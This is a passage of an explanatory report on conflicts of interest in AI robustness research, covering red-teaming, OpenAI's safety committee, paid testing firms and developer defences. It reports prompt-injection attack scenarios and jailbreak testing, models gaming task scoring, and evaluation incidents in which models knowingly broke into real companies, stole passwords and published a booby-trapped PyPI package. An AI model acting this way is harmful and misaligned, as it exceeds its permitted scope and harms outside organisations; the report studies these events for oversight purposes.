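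Individuals have the least protection among outside attackers. If they red-team through a company's bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws, the company sets the terms. If they work outside one, they can publish what they like but may lose their accounts. A jailbreak posted on social media rarely comes with the model version, the number of failed attempts or a check that the answer was correct, so it is weak evidence of how easy the model is to break.

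### Rivals testing each other

Rival companies have skill and computing power that most outsiders lack, and a commercial reason to look hard for flaws. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. But OpenAI also praised how well Claude followed the order of priority among its instructions, and Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

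The tests were a better check than either company could have made alone, but each needed the other's cooperation. A company that expects a rival to test its models next year has a reason to soften its criticism of that rival this year. Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish work on OpenAI's weaknesses may be an example. The tests also covered models that were already on sale, so they came too late to delay a release.

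Little like it has appeared since, and the closest was the 2025 re-test. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. It went to government officials instead of a journal, and Anthropic ended up switching off two models.

That episode probably made companies more nervous about inviting rivals in. According to an Axios report that Willison summarised, one way for Anthropic to get its models back online was to make them impossible to jailbreak, though this might not be achievable. AISI says it has jailbroken every model it has tested. If governments required perfect resistance, a company could get any rival's product withdrawn by searching hard enough for a jailbreak.

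Cross-testing also covers only the companies that agree to it. The four developers in FAR.AI's ranking make 12 possible pairs of tester and tested company, and the August 2025 exercise covered two. It did not include xAI or Google, whose models did worst in FAR.AI's tests a year later.

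## Professors who also work for or advise AI companies

A professor can publish attacks on AI models while having a stake in a company that makes them. A paper's author list shows only part of this relationship. Zico Kolter still works at Carnegie Mellon but has joined OpenAI's board, so any attack he published on Claude would target a rival's product.

### Forms of dual role

Companies can tie themselves to a professor in several ways, and some of them cost very little.

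| Form | What the professor gets | What the company gets | What could influence her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave of absence | A company job, with a university post to return to | All her working time for a year or more | Salary, and shares she may keep afterwards |
| Part-time job | Company pay and access while she still teaches | Her skills, and contact with students it may want to hire | Salary, and publication review of some of her work |
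| Consulting days | A fee | Advice on a particular problem | Hope of more work |
| Board seat | A say in the company's decisions | Her judgement and her reputation | Legal duties to the organisation, confidentiality, any pay |
| Advisory role with shares | A stake in the company's growth | Her name and advice for little cash | The value of the shares |
| Gift or computing credits | Money or chips for her group | Goodwill, and research that uses its products | The need for another gift next year |

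Professors on leave, such as Madry, who is on leave from MIT, face the fewest daily conflicts because they do only the company's work. Their position becomes awkward after they return to the university if they have kept their shares in the company. Part-time work is harder to manage because a professor may discuss the same problem with company colleagues in the morning and with students in the afternoon, and only the students are free to publish.

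Professors disagree about whether part-time work has become rarer, and the American earnings records on second jobs can't settle the question because they end in 2021.

Shares create a different incentive from fees of the same size. Suppose a start-up worth $40 million gives an adviser 0.5% of its shares, worth $200,000. If a contract with a developer raises the start-up's value to $60 million, her shares gain $100,000, while an adviser on a fixed fee gains nothing. The shareholder has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even though she has never worked for it and would not appear on any list of people with ties to it.

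Gifts from companies may have the widest influence, even when they come with no conditions. A consulting fee goes to one professor, but a gift can pay for a doctoral student who has never met anyone at the company and whose funding stops if the company loses interest.

### Kolter's posts

Kolter held outside posts long before he joined OpenAI's board. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* lists him as a former chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. He was still working for Bosch and advising Gray Swan when he joined the board. His research includes the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, which means it can be mathematically proven that no small change to an input will change the answer.

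OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon announced the appointment in nearly the same words. OpenAI called him "an invaluable technical director for our governance", and Carnegie Mellon repeated the phrase with "OpenAI's" in place of "our". Such repetition is normal in press releases, but it shows how a university benefits when its professor joins a famous board. Carnegie Mellon would also have to step in if his two posts came into conflict.

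Some ties between professors and AI companies don't appear on disclosure forms. Kolter had followed OpenAI for years and knew its founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, according to O'Brien. Most people who understand these systems well enough to oversee a developer will already know some of the people who run it.

### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Kolter joined in August. Altman left in September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024), and Kolter became chair. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

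The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement in October 2025. OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a company, and it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose that can also make profits for investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee and its chair these rights:

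- The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of OpenAI's models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and of that board's committees as an observer, and receives the information that the company's directors receive.
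- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's.

The second right matters most for robustness because OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The committee could hold back an assistant that sends a user's tax return to a stranger whenever a web page contains an instruction to do so, even though such an assistant could stay below every threshold.

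OpenAI's agreement with California names Kolter as the committee's chair. California can take disputes over it to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI must notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice secured much the same terms, according to its *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The agreements made the committee's powers harder to remove quietly, though Kolter told O'Brien that they largely confirmed powers it already had.

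Outsiders still can't tell which decisions the approval right covers. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general but not to the public. It has also not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, according to a 2026 report by the campaign Not For Private Gain, signed by five lawyers and policy specialists from two advocacy groups. If OpenAI's managers decide that a question is about product quality, the committee may never see it.

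### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. On 12 May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Field and Lopatto (2026) reported the same testimony from the trial. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

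This is the best evidence that a robustness researcher on a board can slow a developer down, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI had good reason to want the testimony, because the case depended partly on whether its nonprofit still had a real purpose. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public has no details of when or why the committee acted. A two-day delay to finish a test and a two-month delay to repair a model would each count as one request. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never made a demanding request.

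The committee's role in the release of GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, almost four months after Kolter testified, so the two formal delays he described probably concerned earlier models. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks that summer and held back larger training runs until 28 August. It wrote only that "we paused" the training, which could mean that managers chose to pause it or that the committee required them to. The committee could have halted the release but evidently did not. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority.

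The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to a model under evaluation rather than a product on sale. But the committee also oversees development, and there were warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these events.

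OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation into the attack. If the committee knew of the warnings, it will be overseeing an inquiry into events it could have acted on. If it did not, the investigators should ask why its chair had not heard of them, since he is entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive. If the directors had not heard of the warnings either, he may not have been entitled to them.

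### Members in late 2026

The committee probably has five members. O'Brien counted four in November 2025, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US Cyber Command. The other two were probably Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Both were members when Kolter became chair and were still OpenAI directors in September 2026. Paul Christiano joined that month.

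Christiano's arrival makes the committee less dependent on Kolter, previously its only AI researcher. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says Christiano will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This helps OpenAI meet another condition, set by Delaware, that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. California's version calls for a "current" director besides Kolter, which could mean somebody who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano was not, so it is arguable whether he meets both versions.

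### Documented and inferred conflicts

In a conflict of interest, the evidence for the private stake and the evidence for its influence are often of very different quality.

| Who | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter, as adviser | Was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan when he joined OpenAI's board | That he gains if OpenAI does business with Gray Swan, or that this has affected a decision |
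| Kolter, as professor | Runs a university department while he is an OpenAI director | That researchers in the department go easier on OpenAI |
| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer | That he prefers earlier releases |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns about a quarter of the company whose releases its committee can halt | That the committee weighs the cost of a delay |

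Kolter's tie to Gray Swan has received less attention than other directors' ties. Not For Private Gain lists six of OpenAI's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to the company or its market, including D'Angelo but not Kolter. The campaign may have considered an advisory post too minor to include, or thought it had ended. OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon disclosed the post in 2024 but did not mention shares, so any claim that he owns part of Gray Swan or profits from OpenAI's choices would be a guess.

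Kolter's position would be more difficult if OpenAI hired Gray Swan to test its models. The main conflict would arise when the committee reviewed Gray Swan's results, because he would have to judge whether a firm he advises had attacked the model hard enough, and a negative judgment could lose that firm a customer. The purchase would be a smaller problem, because OpenAI's managers would make it and Kolter has no vote on the company's board. The committee can also require OpenAI to reduce a risk before a release. More outside testing is an obvious way to start, and it would help every firm that sells such tests, including Gray Swan.

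The nonprofit Foundation has a larger financial stake in OpenAI than any of its directors. When the restructuring closed, its share of the company was worth about $130 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain puts the share at close to $200 billion by 2026. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose nearly $2 billion. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work over the following year. Keeping Kolter off the company's board does not remove this financial pressure, because the charity he serves has the same interest in the company's success as any other large shareholder. The pressure may grow if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner, since a delayed model could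 then move the share price the same day.

### A student's jailbreak

Kolter's two posts could also conflict inside his university. For example, a doctoral student in his department might find a jailbreak for ChatGPT a week before the committee reviews OpenAI's next model. Publishing quickly would help her career, but the committee would benefit from knowing immediately. Coordinated disclosure would resolve most of this conflict, because she could report the flaw to OpenAI, which could tell the committee, and she could publish 90 days later.

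It is riskier for a student to ask Kolter for advice. He may already know from confidential briefings that OpenAI has found and fixed the flaw, which would save her three months of work, but he can't tell her. If he steers her towards another project without giving a reason, he has used the company's secrets to shape university research, and if he says nothing, he has let her waste her time. The sensible solution is for another professor to supervise any work on OpenAI's models.

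One of Kolter's students might choose to attack Claude rather than an OpenAI model simply because it seems more tactful. No rule would prevent this if she never asked him about it, and he would never find out. This kind of influence requires no misconduct, and its only trace would perhaps be a shortage of papers about OpenAI's products.

### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosing a stake in a company does not remove it, and disclosure is useful only to the people who see it. A form in a university's files informs the dean, but a paper's readers need a note on the paper itself. Rules that apply only above a certain dollar amount will also miss some important ties. An unpaid director may have more influence over a company than a consultant who earns $20,000 from it, and shares in a young start-up may have no market price to compare with the limit. A professor who evaluates a company's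 model would give readers more useful information by stating the kind of tie, the rough size of any payment, and whether the company could have stopped the paper.

Altman, who sits on OpenAI's board, testified that he recuses himself from OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has invested, Field and Lopatto reported. Recusal is easy to check for a contract, which has a date and a list of people who approved it. It is more difficult for a release decision, because Kolter is on the committee for his knowledge of attacks. Until September 2026, if he had stepped aside whenever Gray Swan's results came up, nobody with a research background in AI would have been left to question them. Christiano can now question them if Kolter steps aside.

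The recusal that the Foundation announced for Christiano applies to his government job rather than his board role. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and everything concerning OpenAI. The rule is strict because it also covers rivals' models, which he might otherwise judge too harshly. Evaluating models was part of his government work, so the center has lost some of his work to a developer's board, although he remains an adviser there.

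OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon announced no such rule when Kolter joined the board, though one may exist. The agreement with California requires "conflict of interest policies" across OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain says the company has not disclosed the details. The agreement's more specific protections mostly do not apply to Kolter, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Its definition of independence, which excludes anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, covers only the company's board. Its annual training on divided duties is for people who sit on both boards.

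One rule does apply to him when the committee acts on safety and security. Members may then consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits or "any other interest". On paper, this excludes the interests of Gray Swan, Bosch and Carnegie Mellon, but nobody can check a director's motives. Recusal is less ambitious but easier to enforce, because the minutes record who was in the room.

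Divestment, or giving up the stake, goes further. A professor who sells her shares no longer profits from the company's success, and one who resigns as an adviser no longer has a client to please, though either may still have friends there. Divestment is hard to apply to the most common tie in universities, a gift to a professor's research group, because returning the money could leave a student without a salary. It works best for someone with one large stake in a small company, like the hypothetical adviser with $200,000 in shares, and less well for a department head with a dozen minor ties.

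### Part-time oversight

Kolter's critics worry less about his other clients than about his time. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. In September 2026 he and four others signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone whose job was to help the committee oversee the company. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home during the Musk lawsuit. But Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

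Many American universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, or roughly 50 days a year. A chair who gave all of that time to the committee would have 50 days a year to cover all releases and incidents, and none left for Bosch or Gray Swan. He would rely on the company's staff to decide which test results he needed to see, and even if they chose honestly, they might leave out one that would have worried him.

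Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The campaign Not For Private Gain says this ignores the commitments that OpenAI made to the two states. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may only have meant that the company does the technical work. The campaign also found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which staff follow when deciding whether a model is safe to release, had not changed since April 2025 and did not mention the committee's right under the agreements to stop a release. In August OpenAI promised to update it.

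Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, partly because of the power to halt a release. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty. The announcement about Christiano comes closer to an answer, saying that the Foundation's governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

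### Company money and research results

Medical researchers have argued about company funding for much longer than AI researchers have. Drug trials funded by the manufacturer tend to favour its drug more often than other trials do. Companies may design trials in ways that favour their products, publish only the favourable ones, or mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

The comparison with drug trials does not apply to successful attacks. If a professor with shares in OpenAI publishes a jailbreak for Claude, her shares don't affect whether it works, and anyone can test it until Anthropic changes the model. A drug's benefit shows up as a small difference between groups of patients, so choices about whom to include and what to measure can more easily change the result.

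It fits much better when a professor reports that she could not break a model. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ attempts is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If one attempt in 200 would break a model, a tester who stops after 200 attempts has a 37% chance of finding nothing, while one who continues to 1,000 has a chance of less than 1%. A tester who stops at 200 and finds nothing can truthfully report that the model resisted every attack she tried. If she also advises the model's developer, nobody can tell whether she stopped because of that tie or for an unrelated reason, such as a student's need to finish another paper. Stopping early is even more misleading because real attackers learn from their failures.

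Researchers usually have to register drug trials before starting them, so a trial leaves a record even if its results are never published. Attack research has no such requirement. A professor who breaks her sponsor's model and tells only the sponsor helps its customers, but she also withholds evidence needed to measure how company money affects the field. Conferences could recover some of that evidence by asking authors who report a robust model to state how many times their team tried to break it and which companies had paid team members.

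## Testing and security companies founded by robustness researchers

Robustness researchers have founded several companies that attack AI models for a fee, and most of the best-known ones have since been sold or lost founders to an AI developer. Professors can refuse company money, though their research suffers somewhat, but these companies can't because their customers are usually the models' developers.

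### The companies and their owners

Gray Swan has the closest ties to the frontier developers. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, both professors at Carnegie Mellon, founded it in 2023, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Link (2026) lists Fredrikson as chief executive and Kolter as chief scientist in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. Chief scientist is a closer tie to the company than the advisory post OpenAI disclosed when Kolter joined its board. Both men co-wrote the 2023 jailbreak paper, so at least four of its six authors now work for a developer, sit on a developer's board or sell developers a service.

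The table includes two companies that robustness researchers did not found, Promptfoo and Irregular, because they sell similar tests.

| Company | Founders | Founded | Product and main customers | Funding | Owner in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | 2023 | Attack contests, an automated attacker and a filter, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance | $40 million round in May 2026, at a $200 million valuation | Independent |
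| Robust Intelligence | Yaron Singer, Harvard, and a former student | 2019 | Automated tests and a filter, for large businesses | Unconfirmed | Cisco, since 2024 |
| Invariant Labs | Researchers at ETH Zürich | 2024 | Security tools for AI agents, for software developers | Unconfirmed | Snyk, since 2025 |
| Virtue AI | Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo, from Chicago, Berkeley and Stanford | 2024 | Tests and filters, for businesses that use AI | $30 million by 2025 | Unconfirmed |
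| Promptfoo | Ian Webster of Discord and Michael D'Angelo of Smile Identity | 2024 | Open-source testing tools, with users at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies | $23 million | OpenAI announced a purchase in March 2026 |
| Irregular | Dan Lahav, formerly of IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google | 2023 | Tests of how well models can hack, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | About $80 million | Independent |

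Virtue AI may have lost half its founders when Li and Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026. Whether they kept any role at Virtue AI is unconfirmed, but a business hiring it to test Meta's models would need to know. Ilia Shumailov, a former Google DeepMind security researcher, appears to have started AI Sequrity Company, which he listed as his employer on the October 2025 paper that re-tested twelve defences. Its customers and funding are unconfirmed.

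In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026). Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, which mainly protects cloud systems, the same month. Databricks, a data and AI company, also announced that month that it had bought Antimatter, which security researchers from Berkeley founded in 2022 to control what AI agents may log in to. Databricks had completed the purchase in late 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026).

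### How a paid test works

Suppose a developer is about to release a shopping assistant and hires a testing company to find out whether text hidden on a web page can make it buy gift cards for a criminal. (The assistant is invented, but real tests go through much the same steps.)

The two sides first agree on the scope, including the claim the test should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. The shopping test is about safeguards. They also agree on a budget, which can change the result. When AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A developer that pays for a short test may therefore get a reassuring result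 about a model that a patient attacker could break.

Next the testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and the developer grants them access. By default OpenAI offers models that are ready for the public, but it gives some testers early versions, versions without safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, among the outside testers of its o3 model, and said such testers had early versions as well as the launch candidate. The company testing the shopping assistant would want it with and without its filter, to learn which part stopped each attack.

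Gray Swan then attacks the model using people and an automated attacker called Shade, which tries methods that criminals and contestants have already used. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Suppose 60 of 2,000 hidden messages make the assistant buy the cards.

The testers report which attacks worked, against which version and with what budget. They also have to check that the successes and failures are real. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the figure to about six after its reviewers removed cases in which the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

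Only the developer can make most fixes, though testers may recommend some, as Irregular does. OpenAI has said publicly which recommendations it adopted from outside reviewers of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and why it rejected others. Few customers are likely to publish that much.

Finally, the testers attack the repaired assistant. Replaying the 60 messages that worked would be easy but would prove little, so they need new attacks that account for the repair. Gray Swan offers Shade as an automatic retest that runs whenever a customer changes its software. OpenAI doesn't describe a retest in its two posts on outside testing, so it is hard to know how often developers pay for one.

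### Who owns the findings

The best public evidence is a set of contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt lets suppliers, OpenAI's term for the testers it hires, use their own work in research and academic publications only if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The wording allows for both contracts in which the supplier keeps this right and contracts in which OpenAI owns the work and licenses it back.

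Another excerpt makes the supplier's work and the contract's terms confidential from the start, so a tester who signed the contract could not disclose what OpenAI had forbidden her to say.

A third excerpt is less restrictive. Most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has released to everyone. For example, a tester who broke an early version of a model in July could repeat the attack on the public version after its release in August and publish the results, while a supplier would still need approval. Outsiders cannot know which testers have which contract.

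The ban on commercial use is awkward for a testing company because its reports, unlike a professor's plainly academic papers, also advertise its services. A strict customer could object to a report on that ground alone.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research (another evaluator) and Irregular that were published after such a review, so the approval step does not block every report. But the public usually learns of a paid test from the system card, which the developer writes. Developers cite Gray Swan in 11 recent system cards, according to Link. A citation shows that a test took place, but the developer chooses which results to include.

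A supplier under these terms does badly on the five tests of independence. Its testers are independent only in that they work for a different employer. The developer pays the supplier, grants access, approves publication and owns the system being tested.

### What paid testing offers

Scale is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a series of contests in which people try to break AI models. By May 2026 it had more than 15,000 members and had produced over a million recorded attacks, and by December it had more than 23,000 members. No university group could recruit that many attackers, though the membership figures don't measure how many people are active.

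The pay is modest. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, told Forbes that he had entered more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. He began because he found it funny to watch a model fail. The Arena seems to work mostly because people enjoy attacking models, so it is a cheap source of attacks but may be a poor way to get months of patient work on a strong filter.

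Speed matters because a developer may settle on a final version only days before release. A company that already has staff, software and a contract can test that version in time, unlike a doctoral student who needs three months to design an attack. Rushing can also cause mistakes, as Irregular's tests later showed.

Access is probably the most important advantage, since it lets testers find the cause of a failure. A company that works for several developers may also notice that one attack breaks all their models, though its contracts may prevent it from telling them.

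These companies also let robustness researchers work on the newest models without joining a developer. Kolter still runs a university department, which would be much harder with a full-time job at Anthropic.

### How the companies' published work bears on the objections

Critics can object that AI developers are paying the companies that test their models. OpenAI says that no payment depends on a test's result and that some testers decline payment altogether. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but testers may still hope for another contract. This matters less as a company gains customers, and Gray Swan has more than 20, including developers and other businesses. Gray Swan also has an incentive to find vulnerabilities, because it sells its business customers Cygnal, a filter that blocks attacks.

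On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan published a partial answer, a public ranking called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The company pays for these tests itself, controls what it publishes, and lets anyone reuse the results with attribution (Gray Swan, 2026). It contrasts the tracker with its private work for developers, in effect conceding that the private work lacks some of these protections.

The tracker measures how often models cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In one of its first results, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. This may look suspicious, because both companies are Gray Swan's customers and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Favouritism towards customers in general would not explain the ranking, since Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are customers too, but a bias towards Anthropic and OpenAI in particular could.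 The results are public, so other people can check for such a bias.

The tracker is not enough to judge how candid Gray Swan is about robustness. Only one of the tests the tracker describes in detail, on prompt injection, is directly about attacks on a model, and 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks come from a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia, which sells to the developers on the list. A better check would compare the public results with Gray Swan's private results for the same models, but the contracts probably forbid that.

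The open tools are stronger evidence that the founders still contribute to public research. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists nanoGCG, which the company released in July 2024 as a simplified version of the search program behind the 2023 jailbreaks. Three months later it published AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, and reported that agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had limited robustness even to basic jailbreaks. The result was unflattering to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now Gray Swan's customers. Both releases came before Gray Swan's large funding round, so they can't show whether the company has become more cautious since.

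Whether buying a testing company creates a conflict of interest depends on the buyer. Cisco, which bought Robust Intelligence, and Snyk, which bought Invariant Labs, sell security products and are not frontier developers, so the companies they bought can still test other companies' models without an obvious conflict. But OpenAI bought Promptfoo, so a bank that uses Promptfoo to choose between ChatGPT and Claude will be using a tool owned by the maker of ChatGPT.

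OpenAI has promised to keep Promptfoo's current tools open source, which limits the damage. The bank can check whether the tests treat both models alike, and other programmers can copy the code and develop it separately. But OpenAI also plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and its engineers could put their best new work there. It would take a year or two of updates to see whether they had.

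### The tests that Irregular ran

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran. Irregular did not grow out of robustness research. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, identifies Lahav as a former AI researcher at IBM and Nevo as a former Google employee. The company tests how well models can attack computers, not how well they resist attack, but its case is relevant because it sells tests to the same customers as Gray Swan, under the same pressures.

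Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Claude's task was to find a secret hidden on another machine, an exercise known as capture the flag. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Each incident involved a different fictional scenario and a different model:

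- The invented target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped program to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the passwords it stole there to go further into that company's systems.
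- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

These were six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Irregular puts the rate in its advanced simulations at fewer than 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent runs would be about 39%. The true rate may be well below 1 in 10,000, but a company that runs thousands of simulations for every new model can't rely on an accident being unlikely in any one of them.

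Anthropic says either company could have caught the error by checking the internet connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Irregular says such tests are hard to monitor because the models are supposed to behave like criminals, which constantly sets off ordinary alarms. Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

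The events that followed are better evidence of who controls a paid tester's findings. Anthropic discovered its incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July. Anthropic went public the next day, and OpenAI and Meta did so in the first week of August. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Yet Irregular says it had told all the affected developers by late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

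In the meantime, an Irregular spokesperson declined to go into details when a journalist asked whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular's own chronology is right, it already knew about Google. Irregular, the only organisation that knew about all four developers, later explained that it had timed its report to follow its customers' public comments, out of respect for their processes.

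The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that security experts said Irregular's report left key questions unanswered, and that the report neither added new information nor gave the total number of incidents. Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic described three. The companies may differ only in what they count as the problem, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check. Anthropic had promised to publish just one transcript, with redactions, and was discussing a review in which METR would see them all.

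A similar accident at AISI helps show which parts of the story are due to the tester being commercial. In July, AISI was testing models from OpenAI and another developer, with internet access deliberately switched on, when the models went beyond the simulated network. Being a public institute did not prevent the accident, but AISI detected it on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August, and had published its own account, covering 19 separate events, by the next day. One case on each side is weak evidence, though it fits the view that customers' wishes delay public disclosure more at commercial testers than at public institutes.

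An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Irregular argues, however, that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Semafor that a company could follow every best practice and still "probably need new best practices".

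The incidents do not seem to have hurt Irregular commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it. By late September it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), up from $450 million a year earlier. StartupCafe describes it as one of the few specialised suppliers of advanced security tests for AI models, which may be why its customers stayed.

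## Whether the developers' models became harder to attack

If hiring robustness researchers makes developers' models harder to attack, the developers' published defences should show it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described a new defence in detail since 2024. Each defence outperformed its predecessor in the developer's own tests, but attackers have since broken Anthropic's. Only Google DeepMind's team included several of the researchers known to have moved to frontier developers.

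### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

A chatbot reads text from the company that built the application, from its user, and from web pages or emails. It may give a line hidden in a web page as much weight as its user's request. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank these sources, with the application's instructions first, then the user's, then anything the model finds with its tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to a customer's request to answer in Spanish, but not to a request to become a gardening adviser.

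To teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, the team split ordinary requests into parts, such as "write a poem" and "use Spanish", and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They generated some of the attacks with another language model, which they rewarded for misleading GPT-3.5.

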